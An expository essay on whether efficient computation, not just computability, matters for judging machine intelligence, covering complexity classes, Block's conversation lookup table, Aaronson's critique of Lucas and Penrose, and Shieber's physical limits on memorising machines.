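# Whether efficient computation, and not just computability, matters for judging a system intelligent

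## Computability, efficiency and the three claims in dispute

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve at all. Computational complexity theory, which computer scientists built on it in the 1960s, studies how much time, memory or other resources are needed to solve them. Philosophers who discuss machine intelligence have relied mostly on computability. Once they know that some program could produce a given behaviour, they tend to treat its speed and size as a matter for engineers.

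The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this is a mistake. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he concedes that a philosopher can ignore the difference between a computation that takes 10 seconds and one that takes 20, but doubts that a philosopher can ignore the difference between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds. Whether he is right about intelligence depends on what "matters" means, and writers sympathetic to his view have meant at least three different things by it. Stating them exactly requires some concepts from computability theory and complexity theory.

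### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Logicians in the 1930s wanted an exact account of what it is to work something out by rote. Their informal notion was the effective method, of which long multiplication is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

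In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has a paper tape marked off in squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time, and it is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A fixed list of instructions determines, from the current state and the symbol under the scanner, whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, moves the tape, changes its state, or stops. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the instructions of any other Turing machine from its own tape and imitates that machine. Almost every modern computer follows this design in outline.

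According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent claim by another route a few months before Turing published. The thesis ties an informal notion to a formal one, so it is hard to prove in the ordinary sense. Logicians accept it largely because of Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating, and because every later attempt to make the notion exact has produced the same class of functions, where a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. Some functions fall outside this class. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine and starting tape, whether that machine will eventually stop.

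The thesis sets no limit on time or memory. An effective method must finish in a finite number of steps, but that number can be as large as you like. For example, the truth-table test determines whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. The test works for any formula, but a formula with n variables needs a table of 2ⁿ rows, which is impractical to write out by hand for more than a handful of variables. Computability theory doesn't treat this as a defect, because the test always finishes.

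The Extended Church-Turing thesis is a different claim, about speed. Roughly, if any physical device can compute a function in a certain time, a Turing machine can compute it in some fixed power of that time. This is an empirical hypothesis about physics that quantum computers may falsify, and it does not follow from the original Church-Turing thesis of 1936.

### Why every finite function is computable

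Any function with a finite number of possible inputs is computable, because a lookup table for it exists. A lookup table is a stored list of every input with its correct output. A machine with this list built into its instructions can compute the function by finding the input and printing the output beside it.

This holds even when nobody knows the right entries. No Turing machine solves the halting problem in general, but when the problem is restricted to a thousand particular machines, the answer is a string of a thousand yeses and noes. A machine that stores the correct string computes the restricted function, even if nobody could ever identify that machine, because computability requires only that such a machine exist.

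We therefore learn almost nothing about a finite pattern of behaviour from the fact that it is computable. A typed conversation with a time limit can go only finitely many ways, so a conversation table with a stored reply for each one would reproduce it. This means we can know that a Turing machine could hold up its end of an hour's typed conversation without having learned anything about conversation.

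Using a lookup table instead of calculating makes a program larger, as multiplication shows on a small scale. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) describes a child working out 771 times 81 by recalling single-digit products from memory, then shifting and adding. These remembered products form a lookup table with 100 entries. A child who had memorised every product of two three-digit numbers would need a million entries, and for ten-digit numbers the table would have 10²⁰. The school method computes the same finite function for ten-digit numbers with about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition, using the same 100-entry table.

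### How costs grow

Complexity theorists describe how the time or memory a method needs grows with n, the length of the input, and they usually count the worst case for each length. Length differs from numerical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a binary numeral of just 60 digits can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Each added binary digit doubles the work of looking for a factor of such a number by trying every smaller number in turn. Yet Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes at most about five division steps per decimal digit. Both tasks are computable, and both methods are simple enough for a school pupil to learn quickly.

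A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. The table compares the two on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

| Input length n | Steps at n² | Time | Steps at 2ⁿ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
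| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster hardware barely helps a method that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n. On a machine a thousand times faster, a method that takes n² steps can handle inputs about 32 times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ method can handle inputs only about ten units longer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the same reasoning to brains, which could not plausibly have the resources for an exponential task unless n were very small.

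### P, NP and the Cobham-Edmonds thesis

The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. This report calls these problems tractable in time. A problem can also be tractable or intractable in memory or program size, and the lookup table shows why one has to name the resource.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.

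Šekrst and Skansi give the example of a conference with 400 philosophers, 100 beds, and a list of pairs who refuse to share the premises. The organiser must find out whether any group of 100 contains no such pair. Checking a proposed guest list means checking only 4,950 pairs, but finding a suitable list by trial could mean testing every possible group. Šekrst and Skansi put the number of groups at 3 × 10²⁷, but the correct figure is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which makes their point much stronger. A supercomputer testing 10¹⁸ groups per second would need about 10⁷⁰ years or more to test them all.

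The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses a similar case in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. An employee of Facebook's parent company has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every possible group. This is the same puzzle as the housing problem, which becomes a search for 100 mutual friends if two philosophers count as "friends" when they do not quarrel.

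Complexity theorists call a translation of this sort a reduction if a machine can perform it in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete when every problem in NP reduces to it. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first example, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula of elementary logic can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. Researchers have since found tens of thousands more, including the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would yield one for all of them, and P would equal NP.

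Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists expect the two to be unequal, and that even a proof of equality might not supply a method fast enough to use. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that build polynomials by adding and multiplying. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), ranks it as the year's most important result in the field, but it does not settle whether P equals NP.

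The usual criterion for practicable computation is the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which holds that a function is feasible to compute exactly when some method computes it in polynomial time. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed it separately in 1965. Cobham wanted to know whether multiplication is harder than addition because of the functions themselves, whatever machine computes them. Cook (1982) recalls that Cobham stressed the word "intrinsic". Polynomial time suits that purpose because a task that takes polynomial time on one machine also does on another. An ordinary computer can go straight to any place in its memory, while a Turing machine has to move along its tape step by step, but the Turing machine can imitate the computer in roughly the cube of the running time. A task that takes n² steps on the computer takes about n⁶ on the Turing machine, which is still polynomial.

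Experience also supports the thesis. When people can routinely solve a problem for all the cases they care about, they have usually found a polynomial-time method for it. The thesis does not always match practice, since a method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible. It resembles the Church-Turing thesis in form but is less secure.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

The logician Kurt Gödel saw the gap between computability and efficiency before complexity theory existed. In the 1920s David Hilbert had hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists, even for basic logic. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel posed a modified problem, which was to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system of mathematics.

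In computability theory this is trivial. There are only finitely many strings of n symbols, so a machine can check whether each one is a valid proof, and it will always finish with the right answer. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, the machine has about 2ⁿ strings to check, so the search for a proof 1,000 symbols long already falls in the bottom row of the table above.

But nobody had shown that the search must be this slow, and Gödel asked what would follow if a machine could do it in a number of steps proportional to n, or to n². He expected "consequences of the greatest magnitude". A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the statement any further. Machines could then do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Aaronson observes that Gödel's question becomes P versus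 NP if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n. That problem is among the deepest in mathematics, even though computability theory already establishes that a machine can complete the search.

In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow points to a computer-generated formal proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, and admits that he had failed to imagine AI systems finding such proofs within five years. These systems find proofs without any general polynomial-time method of proof search. Gödel's imagined machine has to work on every statement, and when it finds no proof, that has to show that no proof within the given length exists. A system that proves many of the theorems people care about meets a weaker standard, and its failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. This distinction matters for any argument from complexity to intelligence,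 because a mathematician or a program may still often solve a task that is hard in the worst case.

### The Turing Test and three things it might show

In 1950, Turing proposed a game to replace the question whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. These figures, including the one for memory, are part of his prediction. The test itself can run for longer and demand more.

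The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* distinguishes two claims about passing the test. The first is that passing is good evidence that a machine is intelligent, which seems to have been Turing's view. The second is that passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, so that nothing could pass and lack it. A single imaginable counterexample refutes the second claim, however large or slow the imagined machine. It does much less damage to the first, because evidence can be good without being infallible, as fingerprints are even though someone might conceivably forge them.

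Passing the test might be taken as evidence of intelligence, understanding or consciousness, which are different things. Writers on the test often use "mind", "thought" and "intelligence" as if they were interchangeable. Here, intelligence means the ability to respond suitably and solve problems across a wide range of situations. Understanding is a grasp of what one's words mean, or of why an answer is correct. Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A pocket calculator gives correct sums, but whether it understands anything about numbers is a separate question, and whether it feels anything is another. Most arguments from efficiency are primarily about intelligence, and extending one to understanding or consciousness requires a further premise.

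With that in place, the claim that efficiency matters comes apart into three.

The practical claim is that resource limits decide whether anyone can build a machine that passes a given test. This claim is about engineering and physics, and few people dispute it for the conversation table. Someone could accept it and still argue that passing shows little, because a machine small enough to build might pass by exploiting the habits of careless judges.

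According to the evidential claim, intelligent behaviour is good evidence of intelligence when a system produces it within realistic resources. On this view, realistic limits on memory and time rule out giant lookup tables, and any system that remains probably works in a way that better qualifies as intelligent. One can accept this and still deny that efficiency is part of intelligence itself, just as a doctor can take fever as a sign of infection without thinking that fever is what infection is.

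The constitutive claim, which goes furthest, is that using resources efficiently is part of what makes a system intelligent. One can hold this without accepting the evidential claim, because efficiency might be one ingredient of intelligence among several, and a system could be fast and compact and do well in the test but lack the others.

The three claims would fare differently in a world with unlimited storage and instant access to all of it, where anyone could buy a conversation table. The practical claim would no longer exclude anything. The evidential claim, which concerns behaviour under tight limits, would give a judge no reason to trust a pass, since the system being tested might well be a table. The constitutive claim, if it is true at all, would still hold, and the table would still fall short of intelligence because of the way it produces its replies.

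## The table that could pass any time-limited conversation test

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known conversation table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute a behaviourist view that a system is intelligent if it can behave in the right ways, whatever happens inside it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott traces the idea of such a table to a casual mention by the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1956. That same year, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a definition of machine thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". Block later reached much the same conclusion and supported it with a worked-out example.

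### The definition Block attacked

Block begins with the Turing Test as a definition of intelligence and repairs it on the behaviourist's behalf. One fault is that the test makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judge is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so that any remark containing "father" drew a stock question about fathers. It did well in brief conversations, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge from the definition and generously assumes that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without circularity.

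Another fault is that intelligent beings do not always act intelligently. Someone who is paralysed, or who has a reason to play dumb, is not disposed to answer well but still has the capacity to. Block's final version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

Block designed his machine to fake intelligence in every possible conversation without being intelligent. Philosophers had already attacked behaviourist accounts of pain by imagining perfect actors who show every sign of pain and feel none. The same argument from actors seems to fail for intelligence, because anyone who could fake intelligence in every possible conversation would apparently have to be intelligent.

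Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Anyone who defines intelligence purely as the ability to respond suitably must call his machine intelligent for as long as the test lasts. Block takes this as a reason to reject the definition.

### How the machine works

A typist can produce only a finite, though very large, number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly, even if the other types nonsense. Block calls these "sensible strings" and imagines a large, clever and well-funded team writing them all down. To keep the replies consistent, the team might use the ones his Aunt Bertha would give if a nephew asked her silly questions over a teletype.

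The machine that uses the list is very simple. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The tree starts with a branch for every opening remark the judge might make. The programmers attach a single reply to each, and below that reply the tree branches again for everything the judge might type next. The machine only has to follow the branch that matches the conversation so far. McDermott points out that the list and the tree are equivalent, and that the table can be shorter than Block's description suggests. Once the programmers have fixed one reply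 for each position, the judge's remarks alone determine the current position, so the entries the machine searches need not include its own replies.

McDermott adds that, in practice, each stored reply would need a list of times at which to print its characters. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could catch a machine that answered both at the same speed. The judges must also not compare notes, because every interview uses the same table and repeated replies might reveal the machine.

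Following a branch of the tree takes few steps, and their number grows only with the length of the conversation. The table does need enormous storage, which makes the program enormous too, since the stored replies are the program. The test must also have a fixed time limit, because a finite table exists for any given limit, however long, but no finite table covers conversations of every length.

### What Block concluded

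Block argues that the machine can reply sensibly to anything but "has the intelligence of a toaster", so the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. According to psychologism, two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour, yet one could be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence at all.

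Block denies that his argument would rule out every intelligent machine. The objection is that programmers are responsible for whatever any machine does. Block answers that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. But when the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares the table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence that he himself is brilliant.

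The same comparison answers the complaint that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, because people already accept that a performance can mislead when it only echoes someone else's intelligence. Block also doesn't require machines to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade and write journal articles with us, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent. Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that the table lacks, but he thinks a counterexample can refute a definition without supplying a better one.

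Block thinks the argument extends beyond typed conversation. Suppose a Martian's eyes send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At any given resolution, only finitely many such series can occur in an hour, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. Block thinks the same holds for the other senses, and that a robot with a big enough table could match a person's whole range of behaviour.

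*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. If that is right, behaviourism survives. But a behaviourist who takes this line has to say what is wrong with the behaviour, given that Block stipulates a sensible reply to every remark. McDermott doubts that the machine lacks intelligence, because a table might be a mechanically rewritten version of an intelligent program.

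Block's reasoning doesn't depend on the table's size. A table for a ten-second exchange in a tiny vocabulary might fit on a laptop, and its replies would still be echoes. His example is therefore an argument that inner processing matters, but it doesn't settle whether efficiency is the feature that counts.

### How large the table would be

McDermott estimates the size of the tree by assuming that the judge can type up to 500 characters per turn. With 94 visible characters and a space to choose from, there are 95⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length, or about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so McDermott limits the judge to the 10,000 most common words, apart from 40 characters of names and other inventions, with at most 85 words and ten punctuation marks per turn. This leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs, by his own "extremely crude" estimate.

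The tree needs a branch for each of these inputs every time the judge has a turn. McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, each a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Even if each Planck volume could hold one entry, the replies to the judge's first remark alone would fill more than 10¹⁸² universes.

An interview has roughly 50 exchanges, and each multiplies the number of branches by the same factor. McDermott puts the whole tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, but his figures give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, since 367 × 50 is 18,350. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the universe could not hold either tree. The rate of growth matters more. Storage grows exponentially with the length of the test, so an interview twice as long needs a tree whose size is the square of the original. Block knew that his machine was physically impossible as far as anyone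 can tell, and replied by imagining a region where matter is infinitely divisible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later used the finite size of the universe to limit how long a test such a table could pass.

Programmers could shrink the tree by letting branches share material. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name again. The full tree contains a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name. A program that stores the name in memory needs only one copy. Block speculated that a modest number of trees and a collection of such tricks might do as well in the test as most people.

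McDermott disallows these shortcuts. A few of them would barely reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. A program that used enough of them to fit in a real computer would have to represent knowledge and keep track of a topic, which are research problems in AI. He thinks that anyone who claims to have an "almost exhaustive" program that avoids those problems has to produce it. This seems fair, because Block's example appeals to people for how little the machine does, and each shortcut makes it do more.

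### Aaronson's use of the table against Lucas and Penrose

Block asks what it would show if a machine passed. Aaronson uses the same table to ask whether any argument can establish beforehand that no machine will pass. He is interested in arguments that name a task which people can perform and computers supposedly cannot. The most famous relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of formal rules rich enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The philosopher John Lucas proposed the argument and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it. In Aaronson's summary it goes as follows:

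1. A computer that makes deductions by fixed formal rules can never "see" that its own rules are consistent.
2. Human mathematicians can see this, through a kind of direct perception of mathematical truth.
3. Therefore no machine can simulate a human mathematician.

Critics have attacked both premises. Gödel's theorem is no longer relevant if the computer may make occasional mistakes, as people do. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system. A programmer can easily make a computer print that it believes its rules are consistent, and even defend this belief when questioned. Lucas and Penrose would say that such a computer doesn't truly understand what it prints, but then they are no longer describing a task it fails.

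Aaronson thinks there is a more basic difficulty, which arises before anyone examines the premises. People judge one another to be conscious after a short acquaintance, sometimes within seconds. He sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits on the information two people would exchange before reaching that judgment. A table covering every conversation up to that length would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so the function it represents is computable. A result in computability theory therefore can't be what prevents machines from passing the Turing Test, if anything does.

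The table could also pass a test that includes questions about mathematics. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system could prove given unlimited time, but a judge in a time-limited test sees only a finite number of replies. The table can hold the reply a mathematician would give to every question about consistency that the judge has time to ask.

Aaronson quotes Penrose's answer from *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose grants that a computer might reproduce a mathematician's output by chance, though this is absurdly unlikely. But a computer could equally well store a list of false theorems, or a random mixture of true and false ones, and he asks how anyone would know which computer to trust. He thinks the real issue is how people decide which mathematical statements are true, and that the table doesn't address it.

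Aaronson calls this reply puzzling and unsatisfying. Penrose set out to find something that computers can't do, but now argues about how they do it. If we have to look inside a machine to find out whether it understands, computability theory can't help, because it deals only with whether a machine for a given task exists. Penrose is right that a table doesn't explain where its correct entries come from, but that objection is about understanding, and in making it he concedes that the outward behaviour is computable.

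### The exponential-resources conjecture

Aaronson thinks Penrose could have avoided incoherence by appealing to the table's size. He could have conjectured that any program that passes the Turing Test needs time, memory or program size that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so no program can do essentially better than the giant table. If this is true, no computer that fits into the observable universe can simulate a human brain, which is the result Penrose wanted. The conjecture is a form of the practical claim, and the table doesn't refute it.

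The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson a variant in which a compact program for passing the test exists, but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

Complexity theorists use "exponential" to describe growth as inputs get longer without limit, but human conversations are limited in length. Aaronson acknowledges that it may not make sense to extend the test to arbitrary lengths. To the extent that it does, he asks whether the resources needed to pass it grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation.

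He does not endorse the conjecture, and he sees little evidence for it. An ability to solve arbitrary NP-complete problems in polynomial time would be excellent evidence, but he sees every reason to think people don't have it. If they did, they should presumably be able to factor enormous numbers, since factoring is in NP, but they are worse at it than computers. The problems that complexity theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for machines.

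If brains are hard to simulate, the difficulty probably lies elsewhere, and Aaronson considers two possibilities. One is that human talents such as writing poetry are incomparable with NP-complete problems, meaning that an efficient method for either would not yield an efficient method for the other. In that case, no polynomial-time method could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be a problem in NP.

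The other possibility is that people are faster than any machine on special cases with a higher-level pattern. Aaronson's example is the principle that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees at once why this is true, but when programmers translated it into a logical formula, the standard solving programs of 2011 tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. He also suggested that people might remain better at proving deep theorems or designing faster algorithms. Those examples now look weaker, because in autumn 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and found a faster method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers.

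Language models are also evidence against the conjecture. They can hold a typed conversation for hours with a program of fixed size, and in the standard design their running time grows roughly as the square of the conversation's length. Anyone who still accepts the conjecture must believe that no such system would pass a sufficiently strict test, however much it improved.

Even if the conjecture were true, Aaronson saw little hope of proving it in 2011. A proof would have to establish a lower bound, showing that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Complexity theorists could not do this even for P ≠ NP, a precise statement that nearly all of them believed. They had also identified three "barriers", formal results showing that large families of proof techniques cannot settle whether P = NP.

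### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but AI systems had settled many of the questions around it. Lance Fortnow's post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts resolving 372 major open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient methods can approximate the best answer to an optimisation problem. The post adds that the AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved.

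Later that month, AI systems refuted a well-known conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the conjecture concerned the first known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, and held that solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that solves a standard form of the problem in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. OpenAI announced a similar result at almost the same time.

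Such a running time can still outgrow every polynomial, as 2 to the power √n does, so P ≠ NP may well be true. The discovery also doesn't change what anyone can compute. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that long.

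In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both results are lower bounds, which Aaronson had thought so remote. They concern the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant, familiar from school algebra, is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute it. The proofs show that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number.

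Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that this doesn't settle P versus NP because computations that only add and multiply may be much weaker than those an ordinary computer can do. A lower bound for them need not hold for ordinary computers.

A day later OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially as n to the power 9/4, and that no method of the usual algebraic kind can improve on that exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now feels "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

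Fortnow disagrees. On 3 December he wrote on Computational Complexity that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he says no good approach to this exists. A reader named Patrick replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, must once have looked as hopeless, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Fortnow and Patrick are both guessing about techniques nobody has found, though the November results make confident pessimism harder to defend.

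A proof of P ≠ NP would remove the comparison Aaronson relied on in 2011, but it would not establish the exponential-resources conjecture. That conjecture would follow only if passing the test required solving hard problems in their worst cases, which people don't seem able to do. Another difficulty is that nobody has defined a sensible conversation precisely enough to prove how much time or memory it requires, whereas P and NP have exact definitions.

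## What passing a test shows when storage is finite

Nobody can build Block's table. According to the evidential claim, this matters a great deal for judging real machines, because a machine that behaves intelligently with too little room to store its answers must have produced them in some other way. Stuart Shieber has worked out this reasoning in the most detail, beginning with *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that a table could conceivably pass the test, so passing can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks passing can give a judge a guarantee that is only very slightly weaker, and that the difference has no practical importance.

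### Proof by questioning

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier sends randomly chosen challenges to a prover who claims to know or be able to do something, rather than checking a written argument as in an ordinary proof. A bluffing prover will probably fail one of the challenges, and the verifier can make the risk of being fooled as small as she likes by sending more.

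Suppose the prover claims that two networks, each with thousands of dots joined by lines, differ in structure, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. When Shieber wrote, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for checking this in general. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its dots, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. A prover who can compare the networks always answers correctly if they differ, but if they have the same structure, the copy matches both and he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

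Shieber uses this as an analogy for the Turing Test, not as a formal model. The judge wants to know whether a machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly, but she sees only a sample of its replies, and monkeys at typewriters could conceivably produce one sensible conversation by luck. Shieber compares her to someone throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red part, it very probably covers more than half the board.

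Each point on the board stands for a possible series of remarks by the judge, and the red points are those to which the machine would reply sensibly. For illustration, Shieber says that a machine has the general capacity if more than half the board is red, including all the points nobody will ever test. The judge passes a machine that does well on at least three-quarters of k randomly chosen series. The probability that a machine without the capacity will pass is then less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 series and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.)

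A machine can memorise answers to a fixed list of questions with storage that grows only in proportion to the list. But the judge's sample supports a conclusion about half of all possible conversations, and the number of those grows exponentially with their length. A machine that passes by memorising therefore needs an exponentially large store. Shieber also needs the premise that no machine has a store that large, which he supports with physics.

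### How long a universe-sized table would last

In 2007 Shieber estimated that the universe could hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and concluded that a table of that size would fail a Turing test within a minute. He repeated the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He assumed storage of one bit in every Planck volume, far denser than any real memory.

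The judge speaks at 200 words a minute, and Shieber counts five bits per word, or about 16.7 bits per second. Bits here measure how many different things the judge might say. Each further bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so after t seconds there are 2^(16.7t) of them, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each. The longest test it can survive is therefore

t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7 seconds,

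where r is the radius of the store in light-seconds (the distance light travels in a second), and α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere with a radius of one light-second, about 4.8 × 10¹³¹. For the radius of the universe Shieber takes half its age multiplied by the speed of light, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds. This gives a store of 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits, which is about 2⁶¹⁰. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

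Five bits per word, or one bit per character, is a low estimate. McDermott's restricted list of about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs implies 2.4 bits per character, and at that rate the table would run out of storage sooner.

The answer barely changes when the assumptions do, because it depends on the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the store adds one bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds. In a universe ten times older, the store would have a thousand times the volume, and the table would last 37.2 seconds. For the same reason, an arithmetical error in Shieber's 2014 calculation has little effect. It uses 1.6 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths to the metre instead of the correct 6.2 × 10³⁴, which makes the store about 18 times too large but the answer only a quarter of a second too long.

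A table that filled the universe would also be useless in conversation, since a signal would need billions of years to reach most of it. Shieber therefore requires that a signal can travel the radius of the store before the test ends. A larger store can hold a table for a longer test, but signals take longer to cross it. The two limits meet at a radius of 27.1 light-seconds, where the table could cover a test of at most 27.1 seconds. If signals have to make a hundred return trips during the test, the limit falls to 25.7 seconds. The size of the universe no longer affects the result, because signals can't reach anything farther away before the test ends.

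| Store | Longest test | Words from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| A universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds | 124 |
| Largest store a signal can cross in time | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds | 84 |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
| The same sphere at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

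Only the last row uses a density similar to that of real hardware. In his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber writes that a memorising machine could last no more than "a few seconds". This is true at the last row's density, but the limit he derives from physics alone is closer to half a minute.

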